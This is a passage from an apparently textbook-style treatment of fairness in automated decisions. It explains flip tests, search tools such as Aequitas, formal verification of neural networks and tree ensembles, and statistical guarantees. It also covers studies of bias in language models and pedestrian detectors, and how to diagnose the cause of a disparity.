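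| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 salaried applicants | All approved | All refused |
| 500 self-employed applicants | All refused | All approved |

Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, a true positive rate of 50%, a false positive rate of 50% and a precision of 80%. The model therefore satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal precision. But each of the 2,000 decisions would flip if the applicant belonged to the other group, and a salaried applicant in group B has strong grounds for complaint. An auditor who checked only the group measures would have missed this, and running only flip tests would have led a tester to approve the first model.

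Brun and Meliou also argue that the two kinds of requirement usually cannot be met together. If race and income are correlated and the lender approves everyone above a certain income, no decision depends on race but approval rates differ between races. To equalise the rates, the lender has to refuse some people of one race while approving people of another race with lower incomes. The argument assumes the lender wants to lend according to income, since a lottery would satisfy both requirements.

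### A guided search for flips

Random testing is inefficient when changing the protected attribute rarely changes the result. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presented Aequitas, a tool unrelated to the audit toolkit of the same name, which searches in two stages. The first stage tries random inputs and keeps any whose result changes when the protected attribute does. If this happens for 1% of inputs, 300 random attempts will find at least one about 95% of the time.

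Aequitas then searches near the flips it has found by moving another attribute, such as weekly working hours, up or down by one and testing again. More flips are likely nearby because most models give similar outputs for similar inputs. The simplest version chooses the attribute and the direction at random. A second version learns which direction tends to produce flips, and the fully directed version also learns which attributes are worth changing.

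Udeshi and colleagues tried the tool on six classifiers that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. The first two columns of figures give the share of generated tests that found a flip. The last two give the estimated share of all possible inputs that flip, before and after retraining.

| Classifier | Random testing | Aequitas, fully directed | All inputs, before | All inputs, after |
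|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.45% | 70.32% | 3.86% | 2.89% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.22% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.90% | 0.39% | 0.28% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 34.98% | 8.84% | 6.68% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.65% | 0.48% | 0.03% |
| Combination of the last two | 8.23% | 37.90% | 7.73% | 6.06% |

The 70% figure measures how well the search worked, not how unfair the model was. Fewer than 4% of all inputs flipped for that classifier, though that was still more than ten times the share for the ordinary version. Aequitas took 83% less time on average than random testing to find 10,000 flips.

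Udeshi and colleagues retrained the classifiers after adding some of the inputs they had found to the training data, which enlarged it by 23% on average. The share of inputs that flipped fell by 43% on average, but by only about a quarter for the classifier designed to be fair. Their procedure keeps a retrained model only if the estimated share of flips has fallen, so some improvement was guaranteed. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), a later study of more systematic patterns of unequal outcomes, reports that simple retraining did not work and suggests that it may create new weaknesses.

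Other researchers have improved the search. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) analysed the conditions that lead a model to each decision and found 3.72 times as many flips as Themis across 12 benchmarks. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) objected that Aequitas learns one set of preferences for all inputs, although different attributes may matter for different people. The paper's method instead calculates, for each input, the change that leads most quickly towards the model's decision boundary.

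A faster search helps a developer find examples to study, but it does not help an auditor estimate how many people a model affects, because it deliberately targets inputs where the model's decision often flips. A search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than a proof covering every input.

### Applicants who could not exist

A program that fills in forms at random will produce some unrealistic records, such as a 17-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Changing one attribute can have the same effect. If a tester changes only the sex of a married man in the census data, the result is a woman whose relationship to the household is "husband". A model may produce strange results for such a record even if it never treats a real applicant unfairly. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) lists unrealistic tests and the false positives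 they cause among the known difficulties of the field.

When testers change an attribute such as sex, they can exclude cases that the change would make impossible. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, changed patients' sex but left out pregnancy-related conditions and prostate complaints, among others. Testers can also change details that depend on the attribute, such as turning "husband" into "wife". *FlipTest* (2019) matches members of one group with counterparts in the other using optimal transport, a statistical technique that minimises the total difference between matched pairs, so that each person is compared with someone who plausibly belongs to the other group.

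This kind of matching would reveal the gap that the ordinary flip test missed in the lender's model. If each of the 1,000 applicants in group A is paired with a different applicant in group B, at least 300 pairs must receive different decisions, because the lender approved 600 people in one group and 300 in the other. These pairs are more realistic than those in the flip test, but the partners may also differ in income. The lender will say that income is a good reason for a different decision, and the tester can no longer claim that nothing relevant changed.

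Some unlikely inputs may also be worth keeping. Galhotra and colleagues point out that tests that use only real customers can miss discrimination. If hardly anyone from group B has applied for a large loan, perhaps because they expected a refusal, last year's applications will not show how the model treats such requests.

### Proxies such as postcode

A more serious objection is that a model can discriminate without using the protected attribute. Udeshi and colleagues give the example of a city where ethnic groups live in different areas, so a lender's model can infer ethnicity from an address. A flip test that changes the ethnicity but not the address will not detect this discrimination.

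A tester could respond by changing the postcode too. Chen and colleagues distinguish causal fairness, where the tester changes only the protected attribute, from counterfactual fairness, where the tester also changes everything the attribute would have affected. Testing for counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how, for example, ethnicity influences where people live and what they earn.

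*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small hiring program that never reads ethnicity but can still reject an applicant because of it. The program uses years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college, where a lower number is better. It hires anyone with a college rank of 5 or better, and anyone else whose score, experience minus college rank, is above −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the college rank. An applicant with 13 years of experience and a college rank of 16 scores −3 and gets the job. If the same applicant had belonged to that group, their college rank would have been 21, and the program would have rejected them with a score of −8.

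Among 30,000 simulated applicants, the researchers found 2,250 whose result flipped when ethnicity and college rank were altered together. They then used their tool, Remi, to find rules that describe where these flips occur. The idea comes from program verification, where an invariant is a condition that remains true every time a program repeats a loop. Here the condition is that an applicant and the altered version get the same result, and Remi learns where it fails. Its 97 rules covered 98% of the flips. One rule, which covered 301 flips, described applicants with a middling college rank and 12 to 15 years of experience.

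When the researchers used these rules as guardrails around the hiring program, the number of flips fell from 2,250 to 2. For neural networks, where nobody had written the rules down in advance, guardrails cut flips by 40% to 70%. A guardrail can change the decision or withhold it and refer the applicant to a person. A referral stops the program from making the unequal decision, but the person may still treat applicants unequally.

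The hiring example is clear-cut because the program that generated the population specified the effect of ethnicity on college rank. A real lender does not know what an applicant from group B would have earned as a member of group A, and two experts could build different causal models and get different numbers of flips. The employer might also object that it hires on college rank and is not responsible for who attends which college. Whether that objection succeeds depends on the requirement. The tester has to assume an answer, because the test should change the college rank only if the employer must not pass on that disadvantage.

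### Flip tests on language models

Language models read free text, so a name or a pronoun can reveal a protected attribute even if a form has no field for it. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on invented cases from ten areas, including lending, hiring and criminal justice. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average. Changing the prestige of a source or credential flipped 5.8%, and rewording the same facts more positively or negatively flipped 5.0%.

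Language models can also change their answers for no good reason. About 5% of decisions flipped when the researchers altered only punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym. They conclude that the flips caused by changing demographic details are within this noise, and that protections against demographic bias are "broadly effective". Some of their results are clearly above the noise, such as the 22.6% of investment recommendations that changed with the credentials of the source.

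Their conclusion about demographics is too strong. Three models had overall flip rates of only 1.1% to 1.3%, so a noise level of 5% cannot be right for them. More importantly, the flip rate ignores direction. Suppose 22 of 1,000 decisions flip when the tester changes the name. If noise is responsible, about 11 should go each way. If all 22 go against the same group, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though 2.2% is below the noise level. Testers should therefore count how many flips favour each group.

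Changing the name on a résumé seems mostly to affect decisions that were already unstable. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared the effect of changing the name with the effect of rerunning the same model with different random choices. Of the cases where the name made an unusually large difference, 72% to 88% were also unusually unstable when the name stayed the same, whereas about 20% would be expected by chance. Name changes can still disadvantage applicants if they consistently shift these decisions in the same direction.

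A yes-or-no decision can also hide a small but consistent effect. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) instead asked five older language models to estimate salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Each model estimated salaries for every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

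However, the versions differed in more than names and pronouns. The female versions included descriptions such as "understanding" and "people manager", and the male versions "technical" and "technical lead". The researchers chose these words because people often describe women and men this way, but an employer could argue that a technical lead really does earn more. So they retested four of the models on 300 résumés, varying the two kinds of cue separately. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. Using a male name, title and pronoun, the only clean flip test of the two, raised it in four of the eight, and where this effect was detectable it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

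Earlier results differ on which group benefits. Karvonen and Marks (2025), whom Keita and colleagues cite, found bias of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates in favour of Black and female candidates. A result for one model, task and prompt is therefore poor evidence about another, and a lender that uses a language model has to test its own system. A low flip rate would not rule out the use of proxies, since models may respond to features correlated with the attribute, as *Belief-Sim* (2026) notes.

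### What development teams do

Few of these methods seem to have reached ordinary software teams. In 2024, de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 people working on four projects at a large South American software company. The projects involved translating sign language, modelling equipment for the energy industry, using language models in education, and recognising faces. The teams mostly improvised their fairness testing. Data scientists led it, and professional testers usually helped by suggesting scenarios.

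Some of what the participants did resembles metamorphic testing. One described altering images by "changing shirts, positions, and even characteristics of the participants' hands" to reduce bias. Others generated artificial pictures of people missing from their data. They mentioned general metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, though one participant warned that accuracy can be misleading when the data are unbalanced.

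The obstacles interviewees described were poor data on smaller groups, pressure to deliver quickly, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, models they could not see inside, and teams with little experience of fairness problems. This evidence comes from interviews of 15 to 25 minutes at a single company, and other firms may do better. It suggests that such teams need other help more than faster search algorithms. A team can run a basic flip test without a balanced data set, true outcomes, or a view inside the model. However, somebody has to decide which attributes must not affect the result, and what else should change with them.

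## Proving a fairness property, and what each method checks

A flip test can find unequal treatment only among the applications that somebody tries, whereas formal verification covers every input the program may receive. Someone first specifies those inputs and the property precisely. The verifier then either proves that the property holds for all of them or finds a counterexample, an input for which the property fails.

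A simple scoring rule shows how this works. Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score s, adds w points for members of group A, and approves anyone whose total reaches c. The property is that two applicants who differ only in group get the same decision. The rule approves an applicant from group A if s + w ≥ c, and an applicant from group B if s ≥ c. If w is 0, these conditions are identical, so no such pair can ever get different decisions. If w is above 0, the conditions disagree exactly when

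c − w ≤ s < c

Every applicant with a score in that range is a counterexample. If c is 70 and w is 5, the range runs from 65 up to but not including 70.

This argument covers infinitely many scores and works however small w is, whereas random testing can miss the range when w is small. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and w is 0.01, one application in 10,000 falls in the range, and 1,000 random flip tests have about a 90% chance of missing it.

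### Putting the question to a neural network

A neural network passes the applicant's details through layers of small units called neurons, so there is no short rule to reason about. In the networks that most of these tools handle, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero.

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, turn the fairness question into constraints for a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or shows that none exist. They give the solver two copies of the same network, one for each of two imaginary people, and these constraints:

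- Every attribute of both people lies within its allowed range.
- The two people differ in the protected attribute, such as race, and agree in all the others.
- The two copies of the network reach opposite decisions.

Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver shows that there is no solution, the network has the property for all allowed inputs.

Solving these constraints can take too long. Each neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so a solver may have to check 2ⁿ cases for a network with n neurons. For 50 neurons, that is more than a quadrillion cases. Biswas and Rajan gave the constraints for 25 networks directly to a solver, with a limit of 30 hours each, and it reached an answer for only one.

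Fairify makes the problem smaller by dividing the possible inputs into parts, such as people in their eighties who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Within one part, many neurons always output zero. Fairify finds these by calculating the largest sum each neuron could reach, then removes them without changing any decision in that part. If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that output zero in all of 1,000 simulated runs and seem unlikely to output anything else. This step could change some decisions, so any proof then applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers could use the reduced network in place of the original.

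The 25 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons and predicted people's income, their credit risk, or their response to a bank's marketing. Fairify settled 19 of them within 30 minutes each. Given an hour each and smaller parts to check, it settled three of the remaining six. It settled all 22 by finding a counterexample, which is enough to refute the property, and did not prove any network fair as a whole.

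Fairify proved the property for many parts. For one credit network, 199 of the 201 parts contained no counterexample, so a developer can look for the problem in the other two. For 11 of the 12 income networks, however, Fairify finished checking less than 1% of the parts in the first 30 minutes.

One of the counterexamples was an 89-year-old who worked 59 hours a week and whose prediction changed with race, an applicant few lenders will ever see. A verifier covers only the input ranges that someone has chosen for it. If the ranges are too wide, it reports people who don't exist, and if they are too narrow, the proof leaves out real applicants. Fairify lets users restrict the check to a particular population, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week.

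### What size of model a proof can reach

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) speeds up the search by calculating ranges of outputs instead of exact ones. Its example is a tiny network that uses interview mark, gender and years of experience to decide whom to hire. For applicants with a mark of 4 or 5, the network's output lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. The network hires anyone whose output is above 0, so it hires all of these applicants, and gender makes no difference. This settles 12 of the 30 possible pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. When a range includes 0, FairQuant divides the applicants into smaller sets and calculates the ranges again.

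The tool gives the share of inputs for which it has proved the property, which is more informative than a single counterexample. On one of the credit networks, Fairify proved the property for 3% of the inputs in eight minutes, while FairQuant proved it for 58% in seven seconds.

The number of neurons in a network is a poor guide on its own to what a tool can verify. The largest network tested with FairQuant had 10,000 neurons but used only six attributes of each person. In 101 seconds, FairQuant certified 97.6% of the inputs as fair and showed that the other 2.4% were all counterexamples. On the income networks, which had at most 200 hidden neurons but used 13 attributes, it certified between 19% and 91% of the inputs.

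These percentages are also shares of possible inputs, not of people. One credit network had over 435 trillion possible inputs, and FairQuant weights them all equally unless the user supplies a better weighting. A lender's 2,000 real applicants could all fall inside the certified share or all outside it.

For data that fit in a table, such as loan applications, many practitioners prefer models built from decision trees. Each tree applies a few tests, such as whether income is above a certain figure, and the model adds up the trees' results. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use this structure. The tests divide all possible applicants into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same score, so the verifier can compare boxes instead of people. A model with 50 trees, each three tests deep, could in principle have 8⁵⁰ combinations of results.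 The method uses a solver to find only pairs of boxes that contain a counterexample, so it doesn't have to list every combination.

It calculated the exact share of counterexamples in all 25 settings that Zhao and colleagues tried, taking 131 seconds on average. Twenty of those settings involved a protected attribute. The models had 50 trees of that depth, and making them larger did not noticeably improve their accuracy. For this kind of model and data, then, exact verification works on models of a size that people would use in practice.

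Some of those settings used a stricter property, under which two people must get the same decision even if they also differ slightly in another attribute, such as income. An ordinary threshold violates both this property and the individual fairness condition of Dwork, Hardt and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the user ignore low-confidence predictions. This makes the property achievable but can also hide the problem. In the scoring rule above, every counterexample lies within w points of the threshold, so a confidence limit could exclude them all.

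Other recent results for neural networks are more modest. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested a general verification tool on two income networks, with 24 and 50 hidden neurons. When only the sensitive attribute could change, the tool certified 89% and 87% of the people sampled from census data, in under a second each. When the other attributes could vary too, the shares fell to 22% and 27% at the widest margin. They present these results as demonstrations, not as the tool's limits, and note that it cannot yet handle attention, the central mechanism in large language models.

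Verification research has mostly concerned whether small changes to one given input can alter a network's answer. Verifying fairness requires comparing two runs of the network over all inputs. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such comparisons "much underexplored" and point out that methods based on approximate ranges can raise false alarms.

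Developers can also train a network so that it provably satisfies individual fairness over the entire input space, as *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes. Repairing an existing network is harder. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), which combines testing with verification, still found violations in networks that earlier methods had retrained to remove them. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) obtain a proof, but it covers only the inputs used for the repair and similar inputs. They report a measured but unproven average improvement of 93% across the whole input space.

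### Proofs about groups

All of these proofs concern pairs of people. Two groups' approval rates also depend on who applies, so a proof about rates needs a description of the applicants.

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, built a tool called FairSquare that takes this description as an input. They call it a population model, and it is a small program that generates people with specified probabilities. Their main example is the hiring program that Akash and colleagues later tested, with a population model in which members of the minority tend to attend lower-ranked colleges. The property is

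P(hired | minority) / P(hired | majority) > 0.9

FairSquare treats the people whom the program hires as a region in a space with one dimension for each attribute. It fills the region with boxes because their probabilities are easy to calculate from the population model. The total probability of the boxes found so far is a lower limit on the probability of being hired. Filling the rest of the space in the same way gives an upper limit. The tool keeps adding boxes until the limits are close enough to determine whether the ratio is above or below 0.9. For the hiring program, the upper limit on the ratio fell below 0.9, proving that the property fails. When the researchers changed the program to give experience five times as much weight, the lower limit rose above 0.9, proving that the property holds for the changed program.

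FairSquare was also tested on 13 programs that predicted high or low salaries, each with three population models. The property required the programs to predict high salaries for women at more than 85% of the rate for men. FairSquare solved 32 of these 39 problems, proving the property in 21 and refuting it in 11.

The verdict depended heavily on the population model. The first model assumed that all attributes were independent, so women and men had the same education, hours and so on. With this model, FairSquare proved 11 programs fair. The second model allowed attributes to be correlated, and with it FairSquare proved six of the same 11 programs unfair. None of the decision trees among the 11 used sex as an input.

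In Jackson's formula, D, S ⊢ R, the population model is part of D, the assumptions about the world. FairSquare requires the user to write this assumption down, which is better than leaving it unstated, but it cannot check whether the assumption is true. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents a tool that also depends on a population model. The tool samples random people from the model instead of calculating exactly, so its verdict has a tiny chance of being wrong.

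A lender that chooses its own population model can pick one that makes its program look fair. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) suggests that a government agency could publish a model, perhaps based on census data, and require organisations to assess their programs against it. That would remove the lender's choice, but a census describes the whole population, and the people who apply to one lender may be quite different. For a property like equal opportunity, the model would also have to include who would repay, which nobody knows for refused applicants.

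### Guarantees from data

A developer can avoid writing a population model by relying on a sample of real cases, at the cost of some certainty. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose training algorithms that meet a condition of this form:

P(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g measures some unwanted behaviour in the model that the algorithm returns, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of that behaviour. If a lender wants true positive rates within five percentage points of each other, g is the gap between them minus 0.05. With δ at 0.05, a training run on fresh data has at most a 1 in 20 chance of returning a model that breaks the limit.

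The algorithm divides the data in two. It uses the first part to choose a candidate model and the second to test whether there is enough evidence that the candidate meets the condition. If there isn't, it returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new algorithm kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. In a second experiment, it predicted whether students' grades would be above 3.0 and was tested separately under five definitions of fairness. It reliably enforced each one, while two existing fairness tools each violated at least one.

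Such guarantees need a lot of data. Suppose the lender somehow knew which of its 2,000 applicants would repay, and used all of them for the final test. One standard tool for this is Hoeffding's inequality. It states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the share observed in n independent cases lies within

√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

of the true share. To be 95% confident about both groups together, the lender can set α to 0.025 for each. The margin is then 6.0 percentage points for the 600 good borrowers in group A and 8.5 for the 300 in group B. Although both observed rates are 80%, the true gap could be as large as about 15 points. A less cautious calculation, based on the normal distribution, gives about 5.5 points. Both exceed the limit of five, so the algorithm would report "no solution found". Using Hoeffding's inequality, the lender would need about 3,500 good borrowers in each group to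 pass, even with no observed gap.

The guarantee also assumes that future applicants will resemble those in the data, and it covers only the behaviour that the user specified. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address behaviour "that the user never considered".

### The loan model under three methods

The table compares verification with testing and with the measurement of group rates.

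| | Verification | Testing | Group measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Every input in the stated ranges, sometimes weighted by a population model | The inputs that somebody tries | Decisions about a particular set of people |
| What it compares them with | A property written in mathematical form | An expected result, or a rule such as "changing the group must not change the decision" | A chosen rate and the largest acceptable gap |
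| What a pass means | The property holds for all those inputs, or for that population | No violation appeared in the inputs tried | The gap among these people was acceptable |
| What a pass leaves open | Inputs outside the ranges, errors in the population model, and the rest of the system | All the inputs that nobody tried | Other people, other rates, and unequal treatment that cancels out |
| Who supplied the standard | Whoever wrote the property and the ranges | Whoever chose the expected result or rule | Whoever chose the rate and the acceptable gap |

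Verifying the lender's model is trivial because the model doesn't take group membership as an input, and the proof covers every possible application. A tester who runs flip tests on 1,000 random applications finds no violations, which is weaker evidence for the same property. An auditor whose standard is equal approval rates fails the model because the groups' rates differ by 30 percentage points.

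The proof and the audit differ because they check different properties, not because one method is more rigorous. An auditor who compared true positive rates would pass the model. Given a population model that matched the 2,000 applicants, FairSquare would find that group B's approval rate was half of group A's and prove that the model fails the 85% standard. The lender's claim that the model was formally verified to be fair and a critic's claim that it was formally verified to be unfair could therefore both be true. To assess either claim, a reader needs to know the property checked, the inputs allowed and any population model used.

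Suppose the lender responds to the audit by adding w points to the score of everyone in group B. The gap in approval rates shrinks, and the auditor records an improvement. But every applicant with a score from c − w up to c is now a counterexample for the verifier, and flip tests begin to fail. All of these results are correct, so whether the lender has repaired its model or broken it depends on which property the model should have. That is a question of validation, which no proof, test or measurement can answer.

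## Finding the cause of a disparity

Developers who know that a system breaches its requirement have to find out why before they change anything. If the lender's model breaks a rule about groups that the lender has accepted, the cause might be the wrong constant for weekly pay, sparse records for group B, or a threshold set with only profit in mind. Each cause needs a different repair, and different people are answerable for each. The table starts with the checks that take the least work and those that could make later results misleading if skipped.

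| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coding or data-handling error | The gap disappears when someone recounts the results or corrects the code or labels | Fault of implementation |
| Threshold set for other reasons | The gap changes a lot when the threshold moves and the model stays the same | A choice, or a fault of specification if nobody considered the groups |
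| Wrong target | The model predicts its label equally well for both groups, but the label fits the requirement worse for one of them | Fault of specification |
| Sensor or image limit | The gap disappears among people whose images are equally large, sharp and well lit | Fault of specification, or a choice if the developer turned down a better sensor |
| Too few or poor examples | The gap remains among such people and narrows as good examples are added | Fault of implementation if the data fell short of a written requirement, otherwise of specification |
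| Real difference in base rates | Trustworthy records show that the groups differ in the property itself, and this accounts for the gap | Behaviour that someone chose, by not requiring equal outcomes |

A successful repair does not prove what caused a disparity. Bennaceur and colleagues could prevent most of their simulated car's collisions with children either by retraining the detector or by changing the braking rule. Someone who had tried only one of these repairs would have blamed whatever it changed, either the training data or the threshold in the braking rule.

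### What pedestrian detectors miss

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in a picture and gives the box a confidence score. Its miss rate is the share of people it fails to find. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) reported that several leading detectors found people with darker skin less reliably.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, ran a broader test of eight published detectors. Four (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) recognise many kinds of object, and the other four (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet) specialise in pedestrians. The test images were street scenes from CityPersons, BDD100k, and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Annotators labelled 16,070 people by sex and 20,115 by age, leaving out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. Skin-tone labels covered only 3,513 people, all in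 BDD100k.

The study first appeared as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. The table gives the average miss rates from that version.

| | All pictures | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 26.9% | 21.7% | 41.9% |
| Children | 46.6% | 43.8% | 68.5% |
| Light skin | 31.1% | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Dark skin | 38.6% | 35.2% | 58.0% |
| Male | 23.2% | 20.2% | 36.6% |
| Female | 24.3% | 20.0% | 40.1% |

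All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The later version confirmed this, with an average gap of 20.14 percentage points, up from 19.67. The gap by sex stayed small, at 1.19 points, but the gap by skin tone fell from 7.52 points to 0.44, and the new title no longer mentioned dark skin.

Even the original skin-tone average depended almost entirely on two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 30.7 and 28.0 points. The average gap across the other six was about 0.2 points, and three of them missed light-skinned people slightly more often. For the overall average to fall to 0.44, the two large gaps must have shrunk greatly, unless the gaps for other detectors changed greatly in the opposite direction. The claim in the 2023 title is therefore no longer a safe summary of the study, although an individual detector may still have a serious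 problem.

Darkness made every group harder to detect. In the earlier version, the detectors missed women and men equally often by day, but at night they missed women 3.5 points more often, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. The gap between children and adults grew from 22.1 points by day to 26.6 at night (22.5 to 25.5 in the later version). But the night pictures contained only about 70 children, so the standard error of a single detector's miss rate is more than five points, and chance could explain the increase. Rain made no significant difference to any of the gaps.

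### Counting again before explaining

Part of a gap can come from the way testers count. Li and colleagues followed the usual practice, in which a detector has found a person if its box and the annotator's box overlap by more than half. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are the same size, w pixels wide, and one lies s pixels to the side of the other, the overlap is

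(w − s)/(w + s)

An error of eight pixels leaves an overlap of 0.67 for a box 40 pixels wide, but only 0.43 for a box 20 pixels wide. The larger person counts as found and the smaller one as missed, although a car might well have braked for both. A tester can repeat the count with a rule that requires less overlap. If the miss rate then falls much further for children than for adults, the original rule caused some of the gap.

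The group labels also need checking. *InsightBoard* (2026), which describes a tool for tracking fairness during model training, lists 6,293 adults and 3,051 young people in its version of BDD100k. Li and colleagues counted the same number of adults in that data set, but only 190 children. "Young" may be a wider category than "child", but then some of the adults should have moved into it. Someone's code may instead have classed people with no age label as young. Until somebody finds out why the counts differ, nobody should compare miss rates by age across the two sets of labels.

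Skin tone was unknown for 6,614 of the 10,344 people in the same list. If annotators could not make out a person's skin in a dark or blurred picture, a detector may well have performed poorly on that picture too, so comparing only the people whose skin tone was labelled leaves out many of the hardest cases.

Annotators can also overlook people altogether. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) rechecked its own corrected labels and found two pedestrians missing against 379, or about 0.5%. The overall rate is reassuring, but if children made up the same proportion as in Li and colleagues' data, 379 people would include only about 11 children. Finding out whether annotators overlook children more often therefore requires a sample chosen for that purpose.

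If the mistake is in the tester's count, the detector doesn't need repair. If it is in the car's own code, such as a step that shrinks each picture too much before detection, the car has an implementation fault.

### The threshold and the target

Testers can change a confidence threshold in minutes, while retraining takes far longer, so it makes sense to try the threshold first. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities, comparing people by pose instead of age or skin tone. The detectors more often missed people standing with their legs together than people whose legs were apart or bent. For the detector F2DNet, this gap was 2.9 points at a threshold of 0.25 and 10.8 points at 0.75. For Cascade R-CNN, it was only 2.9 points at 0.75.

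A team might still prefer the higher threshold because a car that reacts to every doubtful shape will brake for shadows. The specification was incomplete if the team chose that threshold for a smoother ride without checking which people the car would fail to detect. If the team checked and accepted the result, it made a deliberate choice, as British police chiefs did when they reversed their higher threshold for face searches.

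A wrong target is harder to find because the model may perform very well on that target. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018 had learned to recognise pedestrians only at pedestrian crossings. She was crossing elsewhere, and the software treated her as an unclassified object. If that account is right, the cause was similar to that of the disparity in the health algorithm, which predicted cost instead of need. The car had to avoid everyone on the road, but its learned definition of a pedestrian covered only some of them. This would be a specification fault, and a test that used the same definition would not have revealed it.

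Human driving is also a doubtful standard for automated cars. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. Some researchers now use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions, and these models may have learned similar biases from human writing and pictures.

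Yoldas and colleagues tested this with 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a sentence about the person and asked each model whether the car should stop, which amounts to a flip test. The small open model Qwen-3 stopped in 92% of scenes when the person's sex was left out, but in 61% when the person was described as female. It stopped in only 10% of scenes with a paralysed pedestrian. Llama-3.1 stopped almost every time, though its rate for paralysed pedestrians was 95%.

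Every description stated that a pedestrian was there, so these differences arose in the decision, not in detection. Better cameras or more pictures of the people concerned would not remove them. But the test does not prove that the models learned the differences from human drivers. For example, a model may have treated a paralysed person as less likely to be about to step into the road. The models were also not driving cars. A developer who plans to use one should run the same test on it, and compare stopping rates separately from detection rates.

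### Small images and scarce examples

Children are small, which limits what a camera can record of them. A simple camera model gives a person's height in the picture as

h = f × H/d

where H is the person's real height, d the distance, and f a constant of the camera, measured in pixels. If f is 1,500, an adult 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels tall in the picture at 30 metres, and a child of 1.1 metres is 55 pixels tall. The child reaches 85 pixels only at about 19 metres. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers the difference in three quarters of a second, which is time it could have spent braking.

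Many pedestrians appear so small in the image that they are near the limit of what one camera can show. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) reports that 83.2% of the pedestrians a roadside system detected filled less than 2,000 square pixels, about the area of a 28-by-71-pixel box. The paper recommends adding other sensors, including thermal cameras at night.

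Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to this limit, because both children and missed pedestrians tend to have smaller boxes. That pattern would also appear if the detectors had learned too little about children. To separate the two explanations, a tester can compare children with adults whose boxes are equally tall. If the gap disappears, size was the cause. Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked pose in a similar way by repeating their analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall. All the gaps kept the same direction and changed little, so image size did not explain them.

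A sensor limit can still be someone's fault, because somebody specified what the car should do with that sensor. If the specification requires the car to stop for a child at 30 metres in the dark and the camera cannot record enough detail, the specification rests on a false assumption about the hardware. Simulation can hide this kind of error. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on physical equipment exposed its limits. A sensor limit is also a design choice if the manufacturer knew of a suitable extra sensor and left it out to save money.

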